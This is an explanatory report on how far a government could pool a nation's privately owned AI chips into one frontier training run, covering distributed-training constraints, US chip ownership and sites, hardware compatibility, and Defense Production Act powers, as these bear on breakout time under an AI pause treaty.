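# Pooling a nation's privately owned AI chips into one state training run

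## What it takes to train one model on chips in many places

AI chips are processors for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models require. Analysts often gauge a country's strength in AI by adding up the computing power of all the AI chips on its soil, whoever owns them and wherever they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for instance, puts the US share of the computing power in a dataset of 500 large systems at about 75 per cent, and China's at 15 per cent. A national total can include millions of chips, but no single training run uses all of them, because they belong to many firms, sit in many data centres, and mostly do other work. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s. The largest single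 data centre at that time, on Epoch AI's timeline of record-holders, had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, or 3 per cent of the world total.

Pooling means using chips from several owners or sites to train one model. What share of a country's chips could its government pool?

What it takes to train one model on chips in many places matters to anyone who wants to limit AI by treaty, because a state might abandon the treaty and rush to build a frontier model. This is called breakout, and it requires a frontier run, which is a training run about as large as the largest any developer has done at the time. The post *AI breakout time*, from September 2026, proposes to define a pause in AI development by how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. It proposes two to three years, following the example of the Iran nuclear deal,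 which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The limit on chips is one of the terms a pause could adjust. The post suggests that if a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 caps each holder at N chips, a pause that permits nothing beyond Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might allow 2N for about the same breakout time.

A cap on each holder's chips restrains a state only if the state cannot combine them. But anyone who assumes the state can combine all of them overnight and without loss will underestimate the breakout time.

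### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them by repeating a cycle called the training step, often hundreds of thousands of times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in detail. The chips receive a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how the prediction error would change if each parameter moved a little. These results, one number per parameter, form the gradient. The chips then shift every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. A batch usually holds between one million and ten million tokens. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million, equivalent to about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

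No single chip can train a large model. A model with a hundred billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes before training starts, and training needs another four to ten times that much memory, but a chip has tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes. So developers spread the work over many chips, which have to exchange data.

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of the model and process half of the batch. Their gradients differ because they come from different text. If each site applied only its own gradient, the copies would drift further apart with every step, and the owner would end up with two models, each trained on half the data. The sites therefore combine their gradients before both apply the same update, an exchange called synchronisation.

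### Three ways to divide the work

The arrangement with two copies is called data parallelism. The gradient contains one number for each model parameter, so each synchronisation moves about as much data as the model itself, but only once per step.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages. Each site holds some consecutive layers, computes its part and sends the intermediate results to the next site. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Each site communicates only with its neighbours, but its chips sit idle if they have to wait for data, so network delays waste computing time unless engineers schedule around them.

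Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. According to Avesani and colleagues, each layer typically needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a model with 96 layers, such as GPT-3, that makes 384 exchanges for every portion of text, and the chips wait for each one. For this reason, *CrossPipe* (2025) rules out tensor parallelism between distant data centres. It suits chips that share very fast local links.

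Researchers disagree about whether data parallelism or pipeline parallelism copes better with distance. *GeoPipe* (2025) and *GeoTrain* (2026) both favour pipelines, arguing that data parallelism synchronises too often. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses data parallelism in its design for a run across 23 sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that explains part of the disagreement: data parallelism does better when the main constraint is delay, because it communicates only twice per batch, and pipelines do better when it is the capacity of the line.

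Whether a pipeline sends less data than exchanging gradients depends on the sizes of the model and the batch. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, a small model with 128 million parameters has a gradient of about 256 megabytes per step. A pipeline sends about 100 megabytes across each boundary between stages for every portion of text. With 16 portions per step, that is 1.6 gigabytes, or about six times the size of the gradient. A larger batch increases pipeline traffic but not gradient traffic, while a larger model increases the size of the gradient much faster than the size of the pipeline's messages.

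Data parallelism has a practical advantage for a government using many firms' campuses, because the sites don't have to match. Epoch AI's design gives each site a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power, whereas in a pipeline one slow stage delays the rest. Engineers can still use all three methods inside each campus.

### Bandwidth, latency and the critical batch size

How long a synchronisation takes depends on the line's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the line can carry per second, and operators can increase it by buying more fibre and switches. Latency is the delay before the data arrives. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of fibre, so a distance of 1,000 kilometres adds about 5 milliseconds each way, and spending more on ordinary fibre does not reduce this delay.

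DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, so its gradient is 10.7 terabits at 16 bits per parameter. A one-terabit-per-second line between two sites would take about 11 seconds to send it, and a good office connection, at 10 gigabits per second, would take 18 minutes. Even across a continent, latency adds only a few hundredths of a second to either time, so bandwidth accounts for nearly all of the waiting in data parallelism at this scale.

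The effect of an 11-second pause depends on how often it recurs. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) converts to about 235,000 steps. Spread over 100 days, that is one step every 37 seconds. Pausing for 11 seconds at each step would slow the run but leave it feasible, while pausing for 18 minutes would make it impractical. Engineers could hide some of the 11 seconds by sending the first parts of the gradient while the chips still compute the rest.

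The natural remedy is a bigger batch, since fewer steps mean fewer synchronisations. It works only up to a point. More text per step gives a more exact reading of which way to move the parameters, but once the direction is clear, further text mostly repeats it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade with a formula:

D = Dmin × (1 + B / Bcrit)

Here B is the batch size, D is the number of tokens the model needs to reach a given quality, and Dmin is the minimum value of D. Bcrit is the critical batch size, at which D is twice Dmin. The number of training steps is D divided by B, and it also has a minimum.

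| Batch size | Data needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of critical | 1.25 × minimum | 5 × minimum |
| critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| 4 × critical | 5 × minimum | 1.25 × minimum |
| 16 × critical | 17 × minimum | 1.06 × minimum |

Raising the batch size from the critical size to four times that size saves 37 per cent of the steps but requires two and a half times the data, and therefore two and a half times the computing. Training takes a minimum number of steps however large the batch is. Since ordinary data parallelism synchronises at every step, the sites must communicate at least that many times.

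Pooling more chips raises the bandwidth needed between sites, unless the batch grows in proportion. By the usual rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. In a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the time to compute a step therefore grows in proportion to the model's size. So does the time to send the gradient, which means the ratio between the two depends only on the batch size, the bandwidth and the combined speed of the chips. If the number of chips doubles and the batch stays the same, each step takes half as long to compute, so the lines between sites need twice the bandwidth to keep waiting at the same share of the run.

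Longer runs can use somewhat larger batches, which leaves more time between steps. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the training data and does not depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also ties it to data far more than to model size, and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it rises during a run. But the measurements in *Power Lines* come from models with at most a few billion parameters. Epoch AI extrapolated far beyond them to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times DeepSeek's, and still arrived at a step roughly every five seconds for its 23 sites. If the true critical batch size is smaller, the steps must be even more frequent.

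Low-communication methods, most notably DiLoCo, get around the limit by having sites synchronise only after many steps of training alone, instead of at every step. This somewhat lowers the model's quality.

### How large a run the chips could do

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. Four quantities determine it:

run size = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

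Chips differ in speed, so a national total needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, is worth about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI notes that these figures come from specification sheets and that performance in real use can differ.

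Utilisation is the share of that theoretical speed that a run achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, memory and other chips. Epoch AI found values between 17 and 55 per cent in past runs and assumes 30 per cent.

One million H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30 per cent utilisation. At 17 per cent the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁷, and at 55 per cent it would be 4.8 × 10²⁷. These figures assume an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. A developer who trains mostly with 8-bit numbers could therefore hope for nearly twice as much computation.

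The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The example is five times larger. But the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so on trend the example is an ordinary frontier run for 2026. A single company could also do it alone. In Epoch AI's timeline, one campus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, was on course to have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Pooling starts to give a government an advantage over a leading firm only when it joins several campuses of that size, or a great many smaller ones.

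### Three kinds of work

All of this describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text. Pre-training is the hardest kind of work to spread over distant sites, and Epoch AI used it as a worst case for its design.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and tolerates slow connections between sites better. The model generates many answers to a problem, known as rollouts, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The sites that generate rollouts need a copy of the model, but it doesn't have to be the latest. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copy is often two to five steps old, according to Epoch AI, so the chips can keep working while new parameters are sent. Generating the answers also takes more chip time than the gradient calculation that follows. The larger the share of a frontier run that goes to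 rollouts, the more of the run a government could assign to remote or poorly connected sites.

Serving users is even easier to spread out, because each site can answer questions independently. It also uses many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government that wanted those chips for a single training run would have to halt the services and experiments running on them.

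### Four conditions

Every term in the formula for run size depends on something that a government would have to secure. It can count a chip only if it has the legal power to make the owner, and anyone renting the chip, give up its use. It also needs compatible hardware and software, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon each design their own chips, and code written for one does not run unchanged on another. Utilisation depends on the network between the sites, and a slow network can cut it from 30 per cent to almost zero. The length of the run depends on how much time is left after court cases, laying new fibre and rewriting code. If a government has a year before other states respond and spends nine months on preparation, it has about 90 days left to train.

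## Who owns and uses the AI chips in the United States

At the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The rest belonged to SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX), smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many other holders.

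All of these figures are worldwide. They count chips by owner, and American companies run some of their chips abroad. Oracle, for instance, has a site on the Indonesian island of Batam with about 84,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a separate estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China. The similarity between the 72 per cent and the five companies' 71 per cent is a coincidence.

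Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 14 million would have been in the United States. Fewer were running, because new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide at that time. If the US share of these was the same, roughly 9 to 12 million were operating in the United States.

That breakdown by owner stops in December 2025, and the fleet has grown a great deal since. Makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, going by the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a growth rate for quarterly sales of about 2.5 times a year. If that rate held, makers sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, which would bring the world total to about 42 million and the American total to about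 30 million. One later figure fits this extrapolation. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's number for the end of 2025.

No company publishes a full list of its chips, so all these numbers are inferred. Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from chip makers' revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among buyers. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's statements that its largest customers account for roughly half of its data centre revenue. It splits that half using analysts' estimates (for 2025, about 21 per cent of the revenue came from Microsoft and 13 per cent from Meta) and compares the result with the companies' capital spending. For most of the sales estimates, the top of the 90 per cent range is about twice the bottom. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain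 for Amazon. For Google's whole fleet, the range is 4.3 to 5.9 million.

The federal government owns very few of the country's AI chips. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the share held by governments and universities shrank as companies built larger systems. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice and Equinox, as announced or under installation in July 2026. Together they will have 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which is a quarter of SpaceXAI's capacity at one site.

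### The developers who use the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs draw on their parent companies' chips, but get only part of them. Epoch AI estimates what each of the five largest developers had at its disposal in December 2025, again worldwide:

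| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | its own |

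Some rows rest on better evidence than others. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts at about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, based on the 16.3 billion dollars OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million, so the OpenAI estimate is fairly reliable. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much power Anthropic had. DeepMind's combines three estimates: Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents, 69 per cent of them are running, and 46 per cent of those are for DeepMind. Meta's depends on how the company divides its chips between its AI lab and its advertising business, and Epoch AI describes its guess at that split as "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

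The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. If OpenAI's true figure is at the bottom of its range, the ratio is about 4.5. If DeepMind's is at the top of its range, DeepMind had the most, and the total is about 2.8 times what it had.

A government that pooled all five developers' chips without any loss would have three and a half times the leader's computing power, roughly what the leader could expect to have by itself within a year. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold in 2025, and at that pace a company grows 3.5-fold in 11 months. Pooling would be worth more under a treaty that had frozen chip purchases, because the leader could not reach that level by waiting. Adding every other working chip in the country would have raised the pool to between five and seven times the leader's computing power at the end of 2025.

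A government could also gain a lot from one developer's chips alone. OpenAI used half its chips for research in 2025. If most of that half went to experiments, as most of its research computing did in 2024, final training runs used less than a quarter of its chips, averaged over the year. Using all of them for one run would give that run more than four times the usual share, a bigger gain than adding the other four developers' chips. The government also wouldn't have to merge rival companies' code, though OpenAI's chips are at several sites and rented from several companies.

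The leading AI companies' share of chips is also growing, which reduces how much pooling can add. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the world total would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five years.

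Renting gives several parties a claim on the same chip. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and other data centres serve as collateral for loans. But a whole site can pass to a new user by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor SpaceXAI for up to 15 billion dollars a year.

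### Where the chips stand

The record site of December 2025, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle in Indiana, held 2.3 per cent of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by then. A year earlier the record-holder had about 1.5 per cent. In November 2026 Colossus 2 had somewhat under 3 per cent, if the extrapolated world total is right. The largest sites have therefore grown a little faster than the fleet as a whole, from a very low share. Epoch AI's five largest in November 2026 were:

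| Site | Owner | Main users | Main chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | Nvidia | 1.11 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Trainium | 0.82 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Nvidia | 0.77 million |
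| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google DeepMind | TPU | 0.64 million |

Together they had 4.4 million, perhaps 15 per cent of the American total. To get them, a government would have to deal with five owners, at least five users and three makes of chip.

Each site beyond these five adds less. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026, some of them outside the United States, held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The rest is in places that are smaller or that nobody outside the industry has identified. Air Street Press, which relies mostly on public disclosures, could locate about 461,000 working Nvidia Hopper chips by July 2026, yet Nvidia sold an estimated 2.7 million of them in 2024 alone. A government would need an inventory of the chips before it could pool them, and no public inventory exists.

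A single site with a million H100-equivalents may not have a million that can work on the same model. Epoch AI's rule of thumb treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that several users may share one. The counts are also inexact, because analysts often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and then convert power into chips. For the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth four times out of five. In June 2026 it credited Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio with 760,000 H100-equivalents and projected a million by October. Prometheus is missing from the November top five, which implies that Epoch AI has since cut the estimate to below 640,000.

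Single sites will soon be much larger. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projects 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion at the start of 2028. Either site would have most of the combined capacity of the five largest sites in November 2026, without needing a long-distance network to connect its chips.

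### Chips of different makes

Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, around 65 per cent of the world total. Google's TPUs made up another 3.7 million. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to 0.9 million H100s because each has about two thirds of an H100's computing power. AMD's chips made up a smaller share, and Meta alone owned nearly half a million H100-equivalents of them.

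Chips with the same rating in H100-equivalents are not directly interchangeable. A developer usually describes a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, in a form that is largely independent of the hardware. Small programs called kernels carry out the individual operations, and engineers tune these to the memory and circuits of a particular chip. They write kernels for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. TPUs, Trainium and AMD chips each have a different compiler and different libraries. To move a model from Nvidia chips to one of these, engineers have to rewrite the CUDA kernels, check that they give the same results, and tune them again, because the first working version may run at a fraction of the chip's speed.

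The chips also use different number formats. An 8-bit floating-point number uses some of its bits for the digits and others for the scale. Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X interpret the scale one step apart, so the same eight bits stand for a number half as large on the AMD chip as on the Nvidia chip. Engineers can easily correct for this, but if they overlook it, the run will be wrong without any error message. On Google's TPUs before the seventh version, the fast 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, and training normally needs fractions. A run that uses 8-bit floating point on Nvidia chips would have to use 16 bits on those TPUs, at half their 8-bit speed. The H100-equivalent count is based on either kind of 8-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

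Nvidia and Google wire their chips together differently. Nvidia's current systems connect 72 chips through switches, so any chip in the group can reach any other directly. Google wires each TPU to its neighbours in a grid of up to thousands of chips, and data for a distant chip passes through those in between. A way of splitting a model across chips that suits one layout can be slow on the other. Each maker also has its own software for moving data between chips.

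A single training run could still use different makes of chip. With data parallelism, each site can use code written for its own chips, as long as all sites train exactly the same model and exchange gradients in an agreed format. Google trained one model on TPUs of different generations in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, though those chips share a maker and most of their software. Anthropic already works with Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, so at least one company has staff who know all three. The different versions of the code would have to agree closely enough for a single run, which is harder than giving each make of chip a separate job.

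A government that needed chips quickly would probably start with Nvidia's. Three of the five largest sites use mainly Nvidia chips and together hold 2.9 million H100-equivalents, and far more engineers know Nvidia's software than its rivals'. About 91 per cent of the AI chip mentions that Air Street Press tracks in research papers are of Nvidia chips, although papers are a poor guide to what companies do in private. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that TPUs are used mostly by Google and a few others. A government that wanted TPUs would therefore need Google's engineers too.

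Some of the newest chips may be of little use for training. OpenAI designed its first chip with Broadcom, which has begun shipping it, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* describes it as an inference chip, built to run models that have already been trained. A national total that counts such chips at their full arithmetic speed would overstate the computing power available for a training run.

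### What the chips do now

At the end of 2025 OpenAI used around 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve about a billion people. If a government took only the half of OpenAI's fleet used for research, ChatGPT would keep running, but the experiments OpenAI uses to work out how to train its next model would stop. The people in charge of a state run would want some of those experiments themselves. Anthropic spent more than half of its computing money on research and training in 2025, so a government could take a larger share of its fleet without cutting off customers.

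Google puts about half of its AI computing power into its cloud business, which serves outside companies, including Anthropic, and business users of Google's own Gemini models. The other half goes to DeepMind and to products such as search and advertising. Meta uses roughly half its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Its advertising brings in over 200 billion dollars a year, and the company credits AI recommendations with much of a 30 per cent rise in the time people spent on Instagram videos. A government could take only the chips used by Meta's AI lab, but taking the rest would cut into the business that pays for the data centres.

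The five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but says it probably goes to smaller language-model companies, openly available models, image and audio generation, biology and robotics. These chips have many users, and a government would have to interrupt a lot of them to gain as much computing power as it would from one large developer.

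Rental prices give a rough minimum for the cost of pooling the chips. Long contracts in 2025 cost about 1.34 dollars per H100-equivalent per hour, and rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. At the 2025 price, renting the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost about 20 billion dollars. Governments have paid more for weapons programmes, so the rent alone would hardly stop a government from pooling the chips. This estimate excludes the companies' lost revenue, the contracts they would break and the effects on customers who would lose service.

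There is little idle capacity that a government could take instead. AI data centres draw 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum power on average, according to Epoch AI, and the gap is due to maintenance as well as idle time. A training run needs its chips continuously for months, so it cannot make much use of scattered idle hours.

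## The Defense Production Act and other American powers over private chips

A government willing to pay could rent many of these chips by ordinary contract. It would need legal powers to get chips from owners who refused, or chips that other customers had already booked. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. A president could very probably use it to make a cloud company run a government training job ahead of everyone else's. Reserving most of the company's capacity would be a bigger step, and would rely on a power that presidents have hardly used since the 1950s. The Act no longer lets a president take a data centre from its owner.

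### What remains of the 1950 Act

The original Act had seven titles. Its opening lines, in GovInfo's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, list "a system of priorities and allocations for materials and facilities" and "the requisitioning thereof" as separate purposes. Title II let the president requisition property, or just the use of it, if the country's defence needed it immediately and the government had no other way to get it on fair terms. The owner had a right to compensation.

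The Defense Production Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953. That year, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII and let the other four expire, including the powers over wages and prices. Since then the president has had no general requisition power like the one in China's mobilisation law.

Under Title I, the president can make firms accept government contracts and fulfil them before other orders, and can allocate scarce goods and capacity. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies for new production. It also allows the government to buy equipment and install it in private plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. A president could use that power to pay for the fibre and switches that connect one company's campus to another's.

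Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers, including one to demand information from companies. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs and owners of large computing clusters report the clusters' location and computing capacity. President Trump has since withdrawn the order, but the power remains, and a government could use it to compile the inventory of chips it would need before pooling them.

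All these powers serve "national defense", which the Act defines broadly. Since 2003 the term has covered protecting critical infrastructure, including computer systems. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used the ever-wider definition to subsidise industries they favour. A president could easily call a frontier training run national defence.

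### In force until 11 December 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. In early December 2026 it is still in force, but only until 11 December. Section 2004 of the latest stopgap funding law, in the text on GovInfo, extended it to that date from 30 September. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

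Federal funding runs out on the same day. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that members of Congress expect to pass another stopgap lasting until February or March. New funding would not automatically renew the Act, since Congress needed a separate section to do that in September. The Act has lapsed before, in October and November 2025 and from October 1990 to August 1991. During the Gulf War, which fell within the earlier lapse, the first Bush administration placed priority orders under older military statutes.

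A lapse would end Title I but not the whole Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that never expire. One protects companies from lawsuits when they obey an order under the Act, and another allows rival firms to make voluntary agreements for national defence.

A House bill would renew the Act until September 2031 and make Title I harder to use. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that a president could then use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August the Senate had no matching bill. An earlier text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also limits control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with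 a possible extension of 180 days. Neither restriction would do much to stop a state training run, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and a hundred-day run fits within a year.

### Serving a government job first

Title I of the Defense Production Act, available on GovInfo, gives the president two powers. The priority power lets the president require that defence contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order", and make any person capable of performing such a contract accept it. The allocation power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defence seems to require.

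The Defense Production Act's priority power is well suited to a demand that Amazon or Oracle run the government's training job before anyone else's. Large cloud companies already rent out whole clusters, so the government would be asking for something they sell. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls priority orders the Act's workhorse and notes that the government regularly uses them for software and IT services.

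Because so many developers rent their chips, an order to one company can take them away from another. If Oracle had to give a government job priority at Abilene, OpenAI would lose the use of chips there without receiving an order itself. The government could reach much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power by giving orders to a few of the companies that rent chips to them.

A developer that uses its chips only for its own models has a better defence. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise. Such a developer could reply that it has never rented out a cluster. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that some federal agencies think the Act can force companies to accept contracts for products they don't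 normally make. Baker doubts this because he thinks Congress would have granted so large a power explicitly.

### Setting aside a share of capacity

The government would need the allocation power to make a cloud company keep, say, 40 per cent of its chips free for jobs not yet defined. Under federal allocation rules, it could issue a set-aside, which requires a supplier to reserve capacity for future government orders, or a directive, which can require a company to divert its facilities from one purpose to another.

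The Act's wording is broad enough to cover computing. Baker calls it the sort of language that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". In CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code, "materials" include components and products, which would cover chips, and "services" include any effort needed to develop or use a critical technology. The government used the Act's allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but presidents have otherwise barely used it since the 1950s.

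Before using either Title I power to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", a president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting normal supply and causing hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the text requires them only for control of general distribution. Diverting a third of the nation's chips would probably amount to such control, though reserving one company's cluster hardly would. Even in the larger case, a government lawyer could argue that the limit applies only to materials and that rented computing is a service.

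The agencies' own rules are stricter. The Energy Department's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, permits allocation only as a last resort, when priority orders would fail or cause severe disruption. The department must spread allocations equitably among suppliers, and no supplier has to give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. Chips would fall to the Commerce Department, but an equitable spread is a natural aim for any agency, and it is close to the worst arrangement for a training run. A fifth of each of the five largest sites would total about 870,000 H100-equivalents, spread across five places and three makes of chip, while Colossus 2 alone has 1.1 million. A government that cared about training speed would want one whole site, and the owner of that site would have good grounds to complain of unequal treatment.

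### Handing over a whole data centre

The Act's text on GovInfo defines "facilities" to include "all types of buildings, structures, or other improvements to real property", except farms, churches and private homes, along with services relating to their use. A data centre plainly qualifies. The dispute would be over "allocate", which could mean deciding whose work is done in a building or who possesses it.

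The history of the Act favours the narrower meaning of allocation. Congress put allocation in Title I and requisition in Title II, which had its own conditions and a right to compensation, and then let Title II expire. If allocation already included taking possession, Title II would have served little purpose. Courts now also expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency has vast economic power. This is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court recently used against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein points out that a major questions objection is weaker here because the Defense Production Act is openly a law for directing the economy, but that it grows stronger the further a demand moves from priority access to existing products.

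A president could get nearly the same result without taking possession of the chips. The government could order the owner of a campus to run one government job on every chip there for 100 days, at the usual rent, with the owner's own staff in charge. This would be a very large priority order, perhaps combined with an allocation directive, and it would have a far better chance in court than an order to hand over the campus.

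### Payment, penalties and lawsuits

The government pays for what it gets under Title I. The Commerce Department's rules forbid suppliers to charge more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one, and let them refuse a buyer who won't meet their regular terms of sale. For chips, the regular price is the market rent, so a Title I order gets the government served ahead of other customers but saves it no money.

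A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime, but the maximum fine is $10,000, which is trivial for a cloud company. The threat of up to a year in prison for the people responsible is a stronger deterrent, and the government can also ask a court to compel obedience. Rozenshtein, following the lawyer Charlie Bullock, expects that a company given such an order would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it, which a judge can sometimes do within days.

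Cloud companies would worry more about the customers they had to push aside. The Act shields companies from liability for damages that result from obeying its orders, even if a court later finds an order invalid. In 1976, a federal appeals court threw out a jury verdict that Eastern Air Lines had won against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War. The court held that the protection applied even to informal government requests to put military work first. This protection does not include reimbursement for costs, however. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse chemical companies for settling claims over Agent Orange, which they had produced under priority orders.

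### Buying new chips: the Vanderbilt proposal

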